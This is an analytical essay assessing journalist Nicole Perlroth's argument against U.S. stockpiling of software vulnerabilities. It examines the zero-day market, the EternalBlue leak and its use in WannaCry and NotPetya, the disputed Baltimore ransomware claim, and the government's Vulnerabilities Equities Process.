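# Nicole Perlroth's critique of U.S. offense-first cyber policy and vulnerability stockpiling

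## Perlroth's argument and the reporting behind it

Nicole Perlroth, an American journalist who covered cybersecurity for *The New York Times*, argues that U.S. intelligence agencies have left Americans and their allies exposed by keeping flaws in everyday software secret in order to use them for spying and attacks. She thinks the United States has worked far harder at breaking into other countries' computers than at protecting its own, and that this has already harmed American companies and hospitals.

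Perlroth had no technical background and was covering venture capital for *Forbes* when the *Times* called in 2010 about a cybersecurity job, according to Wolff (2022), in *Cyberwarfare Reporter Nicole Perlroth ’04 Traces Path to Government*. She spent a decade at the paper. In 2012 Chinese hackers broke into the newspaper's network, and Perlroth sat with the investigators for months while they watched an intruder work office hours in Beijing time. She was also one of the reporters who read the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main U.S. agency for electronic spying. According to the New York Review of Books, her book grew out of hints in those documents that the agency was getting ways into computers from private firms.

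The book, *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*, came out in February 2021 and won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award. That December Perlroth became an unpaid adviser to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. She has since become an investor and is a venture partner at Ballistic Ventures. According to the firm's announcement of her larger role there, *The Former New York Times Lead Cyber Reporter and Bestselling Author Deepens*, she has advised and invested in over a dozen security startups. She also runs her own fund, Silver Buckshot Ventures. Its holdings include Armadin, a startup with $190 million in seed funding, according to Cybercrime Magazine's *This Is How They Tell Me The World Ends* (2026).

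Security companies sell more when their customers are frightened, so Perlroth's investments now give her a financial interest in how seriously people take her warnings. But she had published most of her argument by 2018, and in 2022 she was only starting to think about working with startups. The conflict of interest is therefore less relevant to the book than to her later statements, such as the "vulnpocalypse" warning that Lichtenberg (2026) covered in November 2026 in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*.

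### Zero-days and the people who buy them

All large programs contain mistakes, and those that let an outsider make a machine do what its owner does not want are called vulnerabilities, or flaws. Perlroth used the iPhone to explain the related terms in a talk that UVA Law hosted in early 2022. If a hacker finds a flaw in the phone's software that Apple does not know about, the flaw is a zero-day, because Apple has had zero days to fix it. The hacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to read the owner's messages, follow the phone's location or switch on its camera. If Apple learns of the flaw, it sends out a patch, a software update that removes it. The flaw, now public, becomes an N-day, and phones that never install the update remain vulnerable to it.

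A hacker with a working iPhone exploit can report the flaw to Apple for a reward or sell the exploit to a broker, a middleman whose biggest customers are governments. Perlroth gave the going rates as $2.5 million for a tool that takes over any iPhone remotely and $3 million for the Android equivalent, with companies in the Gulf offering $3.5 million. These figures come from brokers' advertised price lists, so they are offers, not records of sales. Actual payments rarely become public. One exception is the payment to the outsider who got the FBI into an iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino shootings. Perlroth puts it at more than a million dollars.

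The seller must agree never to talk about the sale, because once Apple hears of the flaw it will write a patch and the buyer will lose the millions it spent. So a government that buys an exploit is also paying for the flaw to stay open on every phone that has it. Perlroth calls this the moral hazard of the trade. She told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that software makers do not try to outbid the brokers, partly because very high rewards would tempt their own engineers to quit and sell from outside.

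### The argument in five steps

Perlroth makes her argument informally, in talks, interviews and essays. Its steps need quite different kinds of evidence.

1. *Americans and their adversaries run the same software.* During the Cold War, Perlroth said in Fresh Air's *U.S. Cyber Weapons Were Leaked*, a radio interview from February 2021, the two sides used different technology, and a hole in a Russian machine put no American at risk. Now both sides use iPhones and Windows, and their factories and power plants run the same Siemens and Schneider Electric products. This step is easy to check, product by product, for anyone who knows which flaws the agencies hold. It does not cover everything. Perlroth's own exception is Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, which has few American customers and many among American adversaries.

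2. *Someone else can find or steal a flaw that an agency keeps secret.* To judge the risk of finding, one needs to know how often two parties discover the same flaw independently. For theft a single good case goes a long way, and Perlroth has one in EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that an unidentified group published in 2017 and that North Korea and Russia then used. She does sometimes put the point too strongly. Cool (2021) quotes her telling a Stanford audience that a government holding a flaw makes it "more likely that someone else would find that hole". Silence does not help anyone search. What it does is give them longer to search, which is still a real cost.

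3. *The United States has the most to lose.* In an essay, Perlroth (2018), in *Reflections on Disruption*, called the country the most advanced at attack and also the most vulnerable, because it is the most connected. North Korea, with its thin link to the internet, offers few targets in return. She adds that private companies own 85% of America's critical infrastructure and that no regulation holds them to a basic standard of security. The step calls for a comparison between countries. Perlroth mostly compares the United States with North Korea and with Ukraine, which she thinks got through Russia's attacks because less of it was online. Those are easy comparisons. Germany or South Korea would be a harder test of the word "most".

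4. *American money helped create a market that rivals then joined.* By Perlroth's account the United States was the first government to pay hackers for zero-days and bind them to silence, starting in the 1990s. An early broker told her that the NSA, which had enough talent of its own, stayed out for a long time, and that the customers were agencies like the CIA and even the Missile Defense Agency. Then came Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It also reached computers in 31 countries and, she argues, showed other governments what such tools could do. By 2021 the top bidder for a way into an iPhone was a broker for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. To support this step one needs a history of who bought when, and also some reason to think the others would have bought less without the American example.

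5. *Withholding flaws therefore often costs more security than it buys.* This is the conclusion, and it needs both sides of the ledger. The damage is partly public. The benefit is mostly classified, and Perlroth's own reporting suggests that it can be large: NSA veterans told her that EternalBlue brought in some of the agency's best counterintelligence.

Perlroth objects to the balance between offense and defense, not to all hacking of other countries. In the 2018 essay, she wrote that eighteen people at the NSA worked on exploiting code for every one who worked on protecting it. She also granted that if a terrorist attack succeeded and access to someone's phone could have stopped it, critics would call the NSA negligent. "I’m not saying let’s pull back on offense," she told Janofsky in *Every Attack Was Like a Slightly Deadlier Version Than the Last*; she wanted the country to secure its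 own power grid first.

### What the interviews can establish

Perlroth spent about seven years on the book and interviewed more than 300 people. Two former CIA directors, Leon Panetta and Michael Hayden, warned her that trying to understand the exploit market was a fool's errand. Their warning is understandable, because sellers are hard to reach. Rhysider has interviewed criminals and state hackers for his podcast, but nobody who sells exploits to governments has ever agreed to appear. The organizer of a hacking conference in Buenos Aires told Perlroth that she could throw a stone in any direction and hit a seller, but the young sellers there avoided her almost until the last day. Some later said they had taken her for a CIA agent.

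Other sources did talk to Perlroth. Adriel Desautels, an American broker, appears under his own name in the published extract *Dirty Business* (Perlroth, 2021), while an earlier broker appears under the pseudonym "Jimmy Sabien". Former members of the NSA's hacking unit described leaving to found Vulnerability Research Labs, a company that turned zero-days into reliable tools and sold them to the agency. James Gosler, whom intelligence chiefs kept naming as the godfather of American cyberwar, spoke on the record but would not discuss classified programs.

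The accounts are strong evidence that the market exists and of how it works. They come from different parts of the trade and are consistent with each other. The brokers' advertised prices also support them, as does the NSA's secret budget, leaked by Snowden, which included a line for buying flaws from outside the agency.

The interviews give almost no information about the size of the stockpile. The 2013 budget line of $25.1 million would buy about 25 flaws at $1 million each, the price Perlroth gave in 2018 for the most coveted ones, but it would buy more of the cheaper ones, and the NSA also finds many flaws itself. Her sources told her that the agency keeps a catalogue of its exploits, but she could not tell Rhysider what it looks like or how many entries it has.

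Interviews also cannot show that rivals would have stayed out of the market if the United States had not been buying. Some of Perlroth's own material suggests otherwise. Gosler urged her to study Project Gunman, the 1984 operation in which the NSA discovered that Soviet bugs had been recording the typewriters in American diplomatic offices for years. American officials concluded that they had to catch up, so in this account the United States was following a rival. Perlroth also says that Chinese law now gives the state first refusal on any zero-day that a researcher there finds, so China does not need to outbid anyone for its citizens' discoveries.

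Whether the United States created the zero-day market is also in some doubt. Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho, has maintained databases of software flaws since 1993. In *Perlroth & The First (Zero-Day) Broker*, Jericho (2021) recalls arranging swaps of zero-days between hacking groups in the mid-1990s. He also heard that some hackers had sold flaws to European government agencies. He calls this rumor, and it would take better evidence to displace Perlroth's account. Still, it is safer to say that the United States helped create the market than that it did so alone.

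Perlroth's sources probably over-represent people who worry about the exploit trade, since those who are content with it have good reason to keep quiet. Gosler, for example, talked because he wanted to wake the country up. Perlroth wanted one character to stand for each part of the market, and she told Janofsky that after publication she heard from people at rival exploit firms who were annoyed that she had picked Vulnerability Research Labs. She thought the book was probably "just scratching the surface".

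Some of the anecdotes have also changed in the retelling. In a 2018 version of one, an Argentine hacker, asked whether he sold only to "good" Western governments, answered that the country that had bombed another into oblivion "wasn't Iran or North Korea". On *Fresh Air*, the countries were "China or Iran". The point of the story is the same in both versions, but the exact wording is not reliable.

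### Errors in the book

Martin called the book well researched and recommended it, then published the most useful list of its mistakes. Many are errors of detail. Jericho notes that the book says Stuxnet used seven zero-days, when the usual count is four. The book also says the NSA used a tool called DoublePulsar to implant EternalBlue, when in fact EternalBlue is used to break in and install DoublePulsar. To show what a flaw can do, it cites Mariner 1, a spacecraft that NASA lost to a missing hyphen, though nobody has suggested that a hacker could have exploited that bug. None of these errors affects the five steps of Perlroth's argument.

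The sourcing problems are more serious. The book says, without a citation, that the CIA got onto the factory floors of leading makers of encryption chips to weaken their products. It also says that the agencies hacked into the internal servers of Google and Yahoo, but the article it cites is about Yahoo scanning its customers' email for U.S. intelligence. In *New York Times journalist Nicole Perlroth on the secret trade in tools*, an interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists, Perlroth accepted that the NSA had read unencrypted traffic between the companies' data centers and had not broken into servers, and said she had asked her publisher to change the wording. The corrected version still describes aggressive spying, but it is no longer an example of a hoarded flaw, because reading unencrypted traffic does not require one.

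Martin also objects that the book blurs zero-days, which he defines as accidental flaws, with backdoors, which are deliberate even if they too ship with the product. He calls the point a bit nitpicky, but it matters for policy because telling the maker about a flaw fixes it if it was an accident and does little if the maker put it there on purpose.

The correction that matters most to Perlroth's argument concerns her claim, near the start of the book, that zero-days are "the most critical tool in a hacker's arsenal." Martin replies that most hackers do well with phishing (messages that trick people into letting them in) or with flaws that are already public. The security researcher Robert Graham goes further on his blog, Errata Security (2021), arguing that zero-days are usually worse than the alternatives and rarely used. If they are right, most break-ins would still happen even if an agency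 disclosed every flaw it held. That reduces the benefit Perlroth can claim for disclosure but does not eliminate it, because a single flaw in Windows can do enormous damage even if attackers seldom need one.

Jericho (2021), in *Perlroth, Terminology, and Hyperbole*, collects Perlroth's phrases, such as "digital missile", and complains that they make exploits sound deadlier than they are. The phrases also hide a practical difference, since a software update can disarm an exploit but nothing comparable works on a missile. Perlroth acknowledges this at one point in the book, saying that these were not weapons but security holes.

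Perlroth has generally answered technical critics by saying that they were not the audience. She told Wolff that she had "fact-checked this book to death" and had expected some of the descriptions to drive specialists crazy. She told CPJ that nobody will care about terminology when a cyberattack turns the lights out. That is a fair answer to criticism about the number of zero-days in Stuxnet, but not to criticism of her claim that zero-days are a hacker's most critical tool or her refusal to correct a story linking EternalBlue to a ransomware attack on Baltimore. Those two disputes concern how much harm secret flaws do.

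## What the EternalBlue leak shows

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, is Perlroth's best evidence that a flaw kept secret for spying can end up hurting the public. Within three months of its publication, North Korea and Russia had both used it in attacks that did damage around the world. But Microsoft had released a patch before the exploit appeared online. How much the case supports Perlroth depends on how one divides the blame among the agency that kept the flaw secret, the thieves who took the exploit and the people who did not update their machines.

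### From secret tool to public attack

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how SMBv1, an old version of the Windows feature for sharing files and printers over a network, handled certain messages. An attacker could send a specially built message and run any program on the receiving computer, without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. This made it possible to build worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. A worm on one machine could look for others with file sharing switched on, send them the same message, copy itself across and repeat the process from there.

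The main events were as follows.

- *2012 or earlier.* NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, three former operators told Perlroth and Scott Shane for a 2019 *Times* story that the NZ Herald reprinted. They first called it EternalBluescreen, because it often crashed its targets. According to former employees, the agency kept it for more than five years and never seriously considered telling Microsoft.
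- *August 2016.* A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a first batch of NSA tools online.
- *Early 2017.* The NSA, by now aware of the breach, warned Microsoft.
- *March 14, 2017.* Microsoft released a patch, under the bulletin number MS17-010, for every version of Windows that it still supported.
- *April 14, 2017.* The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with several other tools. Roberts (2017), in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*, covered the alarm that day.
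- *May 12, 2017.* WannaCry, a North Korean worm, began to spread. The next day Microsoft issued emergency patches for old versions of Windows that it had stopped supporting.
- *June 27, 2017.* NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, spread to companies around the world.

The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In September 2016, Fortune (2016) carried a report that investigators doubted both popular theories, another leaker like Edward Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters. Over a year later, officials still could not say whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

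By April 2017 the flaw was an N-day, because a patch already existed. Perlroth does not always make this clear. In her talk at UVA Law she said that the Shadow Brokers had dumped "the mother of all zero-day exploits", and went straight on to WannaCry. Her 2019 story with Shane does mention the patch.

The patch does not clear the NSA of blame. The Shadow Brokers were already showing off stolen tools in August 2016, seven months before Microsoft fixed the flaw. If they already had EternalBlue, they had a working zero-day against most of the world's office computers for those seven months. The NSA also warned Microsoft only because it knew about the theft, so it might not have given a warning if the thieves had kept quiet.

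In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016) counted fifteen exploits in the August 2016 batch, several of which appeared to use zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that American companies relied on. These flaws became public before the products' makers had patched them. They illustrate Perlroth's objection more clearly than EternalBlue does, and are less famous mainly because no attack like WannaCry followed.

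### What the attacks cost

WannaCry was ransomware, which scrambles the files on a computer and demands payment to restore them. It hit more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries, according to The Cybersecurity 202's *Security pros divided over NSA's responsibility for Baltimore hack* (2019). Its victims included the German railways and Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The UK's National Audit Office reported in October 2017 that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and that the NHS had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated more than 19,000 in total. The damage could have been worse, but WannaCry's creators had been careless with their code, and a British researcher quickly found a way to stop it.

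NotPetya looked like ransomware but mostly destroyed data. The attackers got in by tampering with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine, which is how foreign firms with Ukrainian offices were infected. FedEx lost more than $400 million and the drug company Merck lost $670 million, according to Perlroth and Shane's story. Perlroth added at UVA Law that Merck had to draw on the U.S. government's emergency vaccine stockpile, and that workers at Chernobyl had to measure radiation with handheld monitors. Insurers refused to pay some victims, arguing that the attack was an act of war.

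Perlroth puts the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, a widely used figure that comes from a White House estimate. She thinks it is probably too low, since many victims kept quiet. But the figure includes damage that did not depend on EternalBlue, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including ones with the patch.

The exploit and password theft are hard to separate as methods of attack. A reader of Robert Graham's security blog pointed out in a comment that the exploit gave the attacker full control of an unpatched machine, which was often enough to steal an administrator's password and move on to patched ones, so a single unpatched computer could expose the rest of the network. This description of the attack seems right to me, but it does not show what share of the $10 billion in damage would have occurred without EternalBlue.

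### Three ways it could have gone differently

If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the patch would have been five years old when WannaCry arrived. Many of the machines it hit would have had the fix, if only because their owners had bought them after the patch came out. Graham disputes how much this would have helped. In Errata Security's *A lesson in journalism vs. cybersecurity* (2019), he argues that hackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, then write their own exploits. Hackers were still using Conficker, a Windows bug, ten years after it was patched.

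Graham's argument is good for attacks that come years after a patch, but much weaker for WannaCry and NotPetya. He concedes that without the leak, hackers would probably not have had an exploit ready within a couple of months. The NSA's analysts needed most of a year to build theirs, and their early versions crashed. The leak gave North Korea the finished exploit. So disclosure in 2012 would probably have prevented most of the harm from WannaCry and a good part of the harm from NotPetya, though some organizations that were slow to patch might have suffered a smaller attack earlier.

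Of the three changes, only telling Microsoft about the flaw at once directly supports Perlroth's case against stockpiling. The NSA would then have lost five years of what its veterans describe as excellent intelligence. But it could also have used the flaw for two years and disclosed it in 2014, which would have given everyone else three years to patch. Perlroth's complaint that keeping the flaw for more than five years was "inexcusable" is easier to defend than a claim that the agency should never have used it.

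If the NSA had kept the flaw secret and nobody had stolen the exploit, WannaCry would have lacked its means of spreading. NotPetya would have had to rely on its other methods, which might still have done serious damage in Ukraine. The NSA would also have kept the intelligence the exploit provided. Taken alone, this is an argument for securing exploits better, and someone who trusts the NSA to do that can accept everything about the 2017 attacks and still favor stockpiling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not trust governments to do so. After WannaCry, he blamed "stockpiling" and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017). Even perfect security would also have left the flaw open to anyone who found it independently.

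If everyone had installed the March patch promptly, WannaCry would have had few machines left to infect. The National Audit Office found that the infected NHS organizations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps, and most of their infected machines ran a version of Windows that had a patch available. NotPetya would have done less damage, but it could still have spread using stolen passwords. This supports Perlroth's call for more spending on defense, but it does not show that the NSA should have disclosed the flaw sooner, because the patch already existed.

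The NSA had some influence over how fast people patched. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Malware News, its officials warned Microsoft privately but did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. A hospital manager looking at the March update had no official word that a spy agency had lost an exploit for the flaw it fixed. A public warning would also have alerted attackers, but the Shadow Brokers were about to do that anyway.

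Robert M. Lee, a former NSA hacker who runs the security company Dragos, told The Cybersecurity 202 that the agency deserves some blame for losing EternalBlue, but that responsibility shifts to victims the longer they go without protecting themselves. On that view, the NSA bears a good deal of the responsibility for the attacks of May 2017 and much less for an attack two years later.

### The dispute over Baltimore

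On May 7, 2019, ransomware called Robbinhood froze thousands of the city of Baltimore's computers. The attackers demanded about $100,000 in bitcoin, which the city refused to pay. The attack cost the city more than $19 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian Man Pleaded Guilty to Role in Robbinhood Ransomware*.

Perlroth and Shane reported on May 25 that the attackers had used EternalBlue. They cited unnamed experts briefed on the case and wrote that without the NSA's tool "the damage would not have been so vast". Several security specialists objected within days.

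Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee, wrote in CyberSecPolitics' *Baltimore is not EternalBlue* (2019) that the published analyses of the Robbinhood ransomware did not mention EternalBlue. They described attackers installing the ransomware by hand after getting into a network some other way. He thought professional criminals would avoid a two-year-old exploit that was likely to set off alarms and fail. In any case, he argued, once a patch is out it no longer matters who found the flaw, because anyone can study the patch and write an exploit.

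Graham made a similar case but criticized the journalism more harshly. He wrote that ransomware crews nearly always spread with stolen passwords and ordinary Windows administration tools, and that the anonymous sourcing left readers no way to check the claim that Baltimore was different. He also doubted the story's claim that another family of malware had started relying on EternalBlue, which he said probably came from an article that the security firm Malwarebytes had since retracted on that point. But he allowed that EternalBlue could have helped the attackers reach Baltimore's most important servers.

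Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, publicly said it was "simply untrue" that an "indefensible nation-state tool" was spreading ransomware, according to CyberScoop's *NSA points to two-year patching window in remarks about Baltimore incident*. He meant that administrators had had two years to patch, which could be true even if the attackers used EternalBlue. Representative Dutch Ruppersberger, whose Maryland district includes the NSA's headquarters, went further, saying the agency's leaders had told him there was no evidence EternalBlue had played a role in getting into the network or spreading through it.

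The reporters stood by the story. Shane told PBS News Hour in *American towns under cyberattack from an NSA-built software* that EternalBlue was only one component of the attack but had made it worse. The New York Times' *N.S.A. Denies Its Cyberweapon Was Used in Baltimore Attack, Congressman Says* (2019) then cited people involved in the investigation, who said all four contractors working on the city's recovery had found EternalBlue on its network. Their leading theory was that the attackers came in through an open server, installed a back door and then used EternalBlue, possibly with stolen credentials, to look for valuable machines.

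A few days later the malware analyst Joe Stewart examined a sample of the ransomware and found no EternalBlue code in it, nor any means of spreading on its own (Krebs on Security, 2019). The ransomware therefore did not spread itself as WannaCry had. The contractors' theory that EternalBlue was a separate tool remained possible, though Stewart thought it unlikely.

Later evidence has not supported the *Times*'s account. Graham writes in *We are living in 1984* (Errata Security, 2021) that Perlroth concedes in her book that EternalBlue did not spread the ransomware in Baltimore, but defends the larger point that it has done a great deal of harm. An Iranian man, Sina Gholinejad, pleaded guilty in 2025 to taking part in the Robbinhood attacks. The grand jury alleged in his indictment, *United States of America v. Sina Gholinejad* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), that the group exploited vulnerabilities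 with "hacking tools" and sometimes got into administrators' accounts, but it did not name EternalBlue.

The claim that EternalBlue made the Baltimore attack worse still rests on anonymous sources and is best left out of the case against stockpiling. It matters little to that case, because even if the contractors were right, the city had gone two years without installing a patch, and Graham argues that by then criminals would have had an exploit whether or not the NSA had written one. Hackett (2019), in *Baltimore’s Ransomware Mess Is Its Own Fault*, sensibly concludes that Baltimore should have been better prepared, but that this does not excuse the NSA for losing its tools.

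### Other tools that got away

Other American hacking tools have leaked besides EternalBlue. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a collection of CIA tools known as Vault 7, and the Justice Department charged a former CIA employee over the leak the following year.

A more recent theft took place at a private supplier, Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Over three years, its general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the U.S. government and selected allies. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025) in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. He sold the components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, and signed contracts that paid him extra for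 follow-on support.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, prosecutors put the tools' price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the company's loss at $35 million. One prosecutor said the tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices". That statement describes what the tools could do, and the department did not name the affected products or identify anyone the buyers had hacked. The evidence of harm to the public is therefore much weaker than the evidence of theft, which is firm.

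Williams took the components from a company that sold to governments, so his case also does not show that the NSA lost anything from its own stockpile. It does bear on whether better security would be enough, because a government that buys exploits has to trust the seller's staff as well as its own, and here the thief was the man in charge. Perlroth's reporting on the market suggests that there are many such sellers, and the NSA cannot secure them all.

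These cases make it hard to treat EternalBlue as a freak accident, but they don't show what share of stockpiled exploits is lost. The number of exploits that the agencies and their suppliers hold is secret, and nobody knows how many thefts have gone unnoticed. Thefts mostly become public when the thief publishes what he stole or the FBI catches him. The value of keeping the flaws secret is just as hard for outsiders to measure. Former operators say that EternalBlue was used in countless intelligence and counterterrorism missions, but they have not said what any of those missions achieved.

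## How the government decides which flaws to keep, and how often others find them

In principle, an American agency that finds a zero-day must decide with other agencies whether to keep it, under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. Perlroth approves of the idea but thinks it has failed in practice. Judging whether she is right requires knowing what share of flaws the government keeps, which is mostly secret, and how likely someone else is to find a flaw while the government is keeping it, which researchers have tried to estimate.

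### From the NSA to the White House

In the early 2000s the director of the NSA decided whether to keep or disclose a flaw. In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered a plan for sharing that decision, and in 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, issued a formal policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later sued for a copy and got a redacted one.

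That document, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), gave agencies considerable discretion. They did not have to submit flaws they had found before the policy took effect, although they were expected to volunteer especially dangerous ones. The NSA's defensive branch ran the secretariat and was instructed to stay neutral. A board of senior officials decided by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. An agency that lost could appeal, but the redactions hide who heard the appeals.

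For several years little of this happened. A former White House staffer told Healey that the process was "dormant" after 2010, while the NSA continued its own internal reviews. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gave much the same account to the journalist Kim Zetter for her Zero Day article *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

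Obama revived the process in January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, and moved the board to the White House with Daniel in the chair. The public learned of this mainly because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that many websites use. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years and exploited it. When the government denied this, it revealed that it had a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret, and it described that procedure as biased toward disclosure.

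### What happens to a new flaw

The government published a full charter in November 2017. Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose flaws unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. As Zero Day describes the procedure, it goes like this:

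1. An agency that finds a zero-day, or gets one from a contractor or a foreign partner, sends a description to the secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. The agencies have five days to say whether either choice would affect their work. The board includes the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, which use flaws, and departments such as Energy and Homeland Security, which mostly worry about defending against them.
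4. Experts argue the case, and the board votes if the agencies cannot agree.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do it. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year.

If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a retained flaw, it has to notify the secretariat, and the board then has one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only certain organizations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

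In 2014, Daniel published the questions the board asks. Some are about the danger, including how widely Americans use the product, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and how likely someone else is to find it. Others are about the benefit, including how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. There is no formula for weighing the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs the company Luta Security, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to gauge the risk because they don't know how many medical devices or banking machines contain their code, and she doubts the government can do better.

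Daniel also asks whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting the flaw. The NSA relied heavily on such detection with the firewall exploits that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016. According to press reports that Healey cites, the agency had known for three years that the tools were compromised. It adjusted its sensors to look for anyone using them, saw nobody, and did not warn Cisco. Healey thinks this might count as successful risk management. It might, but it left Cisco's customers dependent on the sensors to catch every use.

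Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies do not have to submit a flaw they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding, though they must report how many flaws they leave out. There is also an exception for sensitive operations. The FBI used a version of the first exception in 2016, when it paid to use a tool to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. It did not learn how the tool worked, so it decided that a review would be pointless.

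The exception for purchases is a bad one because it lets an agency skip the review for flaws that it has particular reason to think other people hold. Zetter explains that a seller asks for a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers.

### Perlroth's assessment

At UVA Law in 2022, Perlroth gave the United States "tremendous credit" for being the first country to set up a process for deciding which flaws to keep. She said nobody in Tehran sits around a table debating whether to give Microsoft a zero-day. Healey also knew of no comparable process elsewhere when he wrote in 2016, although Britain's signals intelligence agency had announced that it disclosed 20 flaws to software makers that year.

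Perlroth said that the government's process is "not very transparent" and that EternalBlue shows it was "broken". The phrase "skews too far in favor of retaining" comes from her interviewer, Kristen Eichensehr. Perlroth did not object to it, but she gave no proportion of her own, so it is unclear how far she thinks the process leans toward keeping flaws. She said that officials disclose some flaws and keep others, and that by their own criteria they should be more likely to disclose a flaw in Windows than to keep it. She then applied those criteria to EternalBlue, which the NSA had kept even though it affected the most widely used software in the world and was very destructive in enemy hands.

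She assumed that EternalBlue "would have gone through the VEP process", but this is doubtful. The NSA had the flaw by 2012, when by Daniel's account it was reviewing its own discoveries without involving the White House. The revived process of 2014 did not require anyone to revisit old decisions, and Healey complained in 2016 that reviews were "one and done". EternalBlue is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when the NSA reviews its own discoveries, and of a serious gap in the 2014 reforms. It is much weaker evidence about the rules since 2017, which would have required the board to reconsider a flaw like that every year.

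Her complaint about secrecy is easier to support.

### The official counts

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest included flaws that vendors had already fixed, so by its own figures the agency kept fewer than 9% for national security reasons.

The percentage covers only products made or used in the United States. Healey reports a later clarification that it also excludes flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in software so old that the maker no longer updated it. These exclusions are mostly reasonable, since Americans lose little if the NSA keeps a hole in a Chinese firewall that hardly anyone in the United States uses. A bigger problem is that the figure doesn't show how long the agency held each flaw before disclosing it. An agency that exploited every flaw for three years and then told the maker could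 truthfully report a very high disclosure rate. The figure also gives a minor bug the same weight as a flaw as serious as the one EternalBlue exploited.

The next number came from a leak. In one year, probably 2015, the White House reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two.

The first official count followed a decade later, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, including 29 new ones and 10 it had held back in earlier years. The government does not know how many have since been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

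The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed. The 39 it disclosed would be about 91% of the total if it kept four others that year, in line with the NSA's old claim, but only half if it kept 39. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified version with the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review, but Wyden's office told Zero Day that this is not enough for proper oversight. The public also cannot see how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the ones that defend against them.

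The law requires a public appendix for every year since 2018. When Zetter wrote in early 2025, only the 2023 appendix was available, and the government does not appear to have published another since. Most of the process is set by policy rather than law, so a president who wants to keep more flaws can change the rules, and the public might not notice for some time.

### How large the stockpile might be

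Few official figures existed, so in 2016 Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University estimated how many flaws the government kept. They concluded that it had kept dozens a year before 2014 and only single digits a year after that, and that the whole stockpile was probably in the dozens. Healey thought it would be hard to arrive at a total much above 50 or 60. The estimate leaves out flaws in foreign products and in military systems.

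He had high confidence in the single-digit figure and moderate confidence in the rest. He based his reasoning partly on the small number of zero-days that security companies had caught in use during 2015, about 40 to 54. He argued that defenders would surely have caught more if several governments and criminal groups were each keeping hundreds.

The estimate for the years before 2014 depends heavily on the NSA's 91% figure, so it is not an independent check on the agency. Healey also calculated that the NSA's leaked budget for buying flaws might have paid for 50 to 250 a year. An agency has little reason to spend that much on flaws and then disclose nine-tenths of them, so the NSA presumably kept a far larger share of the flaws it bought than of those its staff found.

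The 10 old flaws in the 2023 count suggest that the recent figure may be a little low as well. In the long run, the government cannot release more old flaws than it has kept. If 2023 was a typical year, the government must be keeping at least 10 a year, and more counting those that other people find or makers fix. But 2023 may not have been typical, and even 20 a year would be far fewer than the thousands some experts had imagined.

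### Two studies of rediscovery

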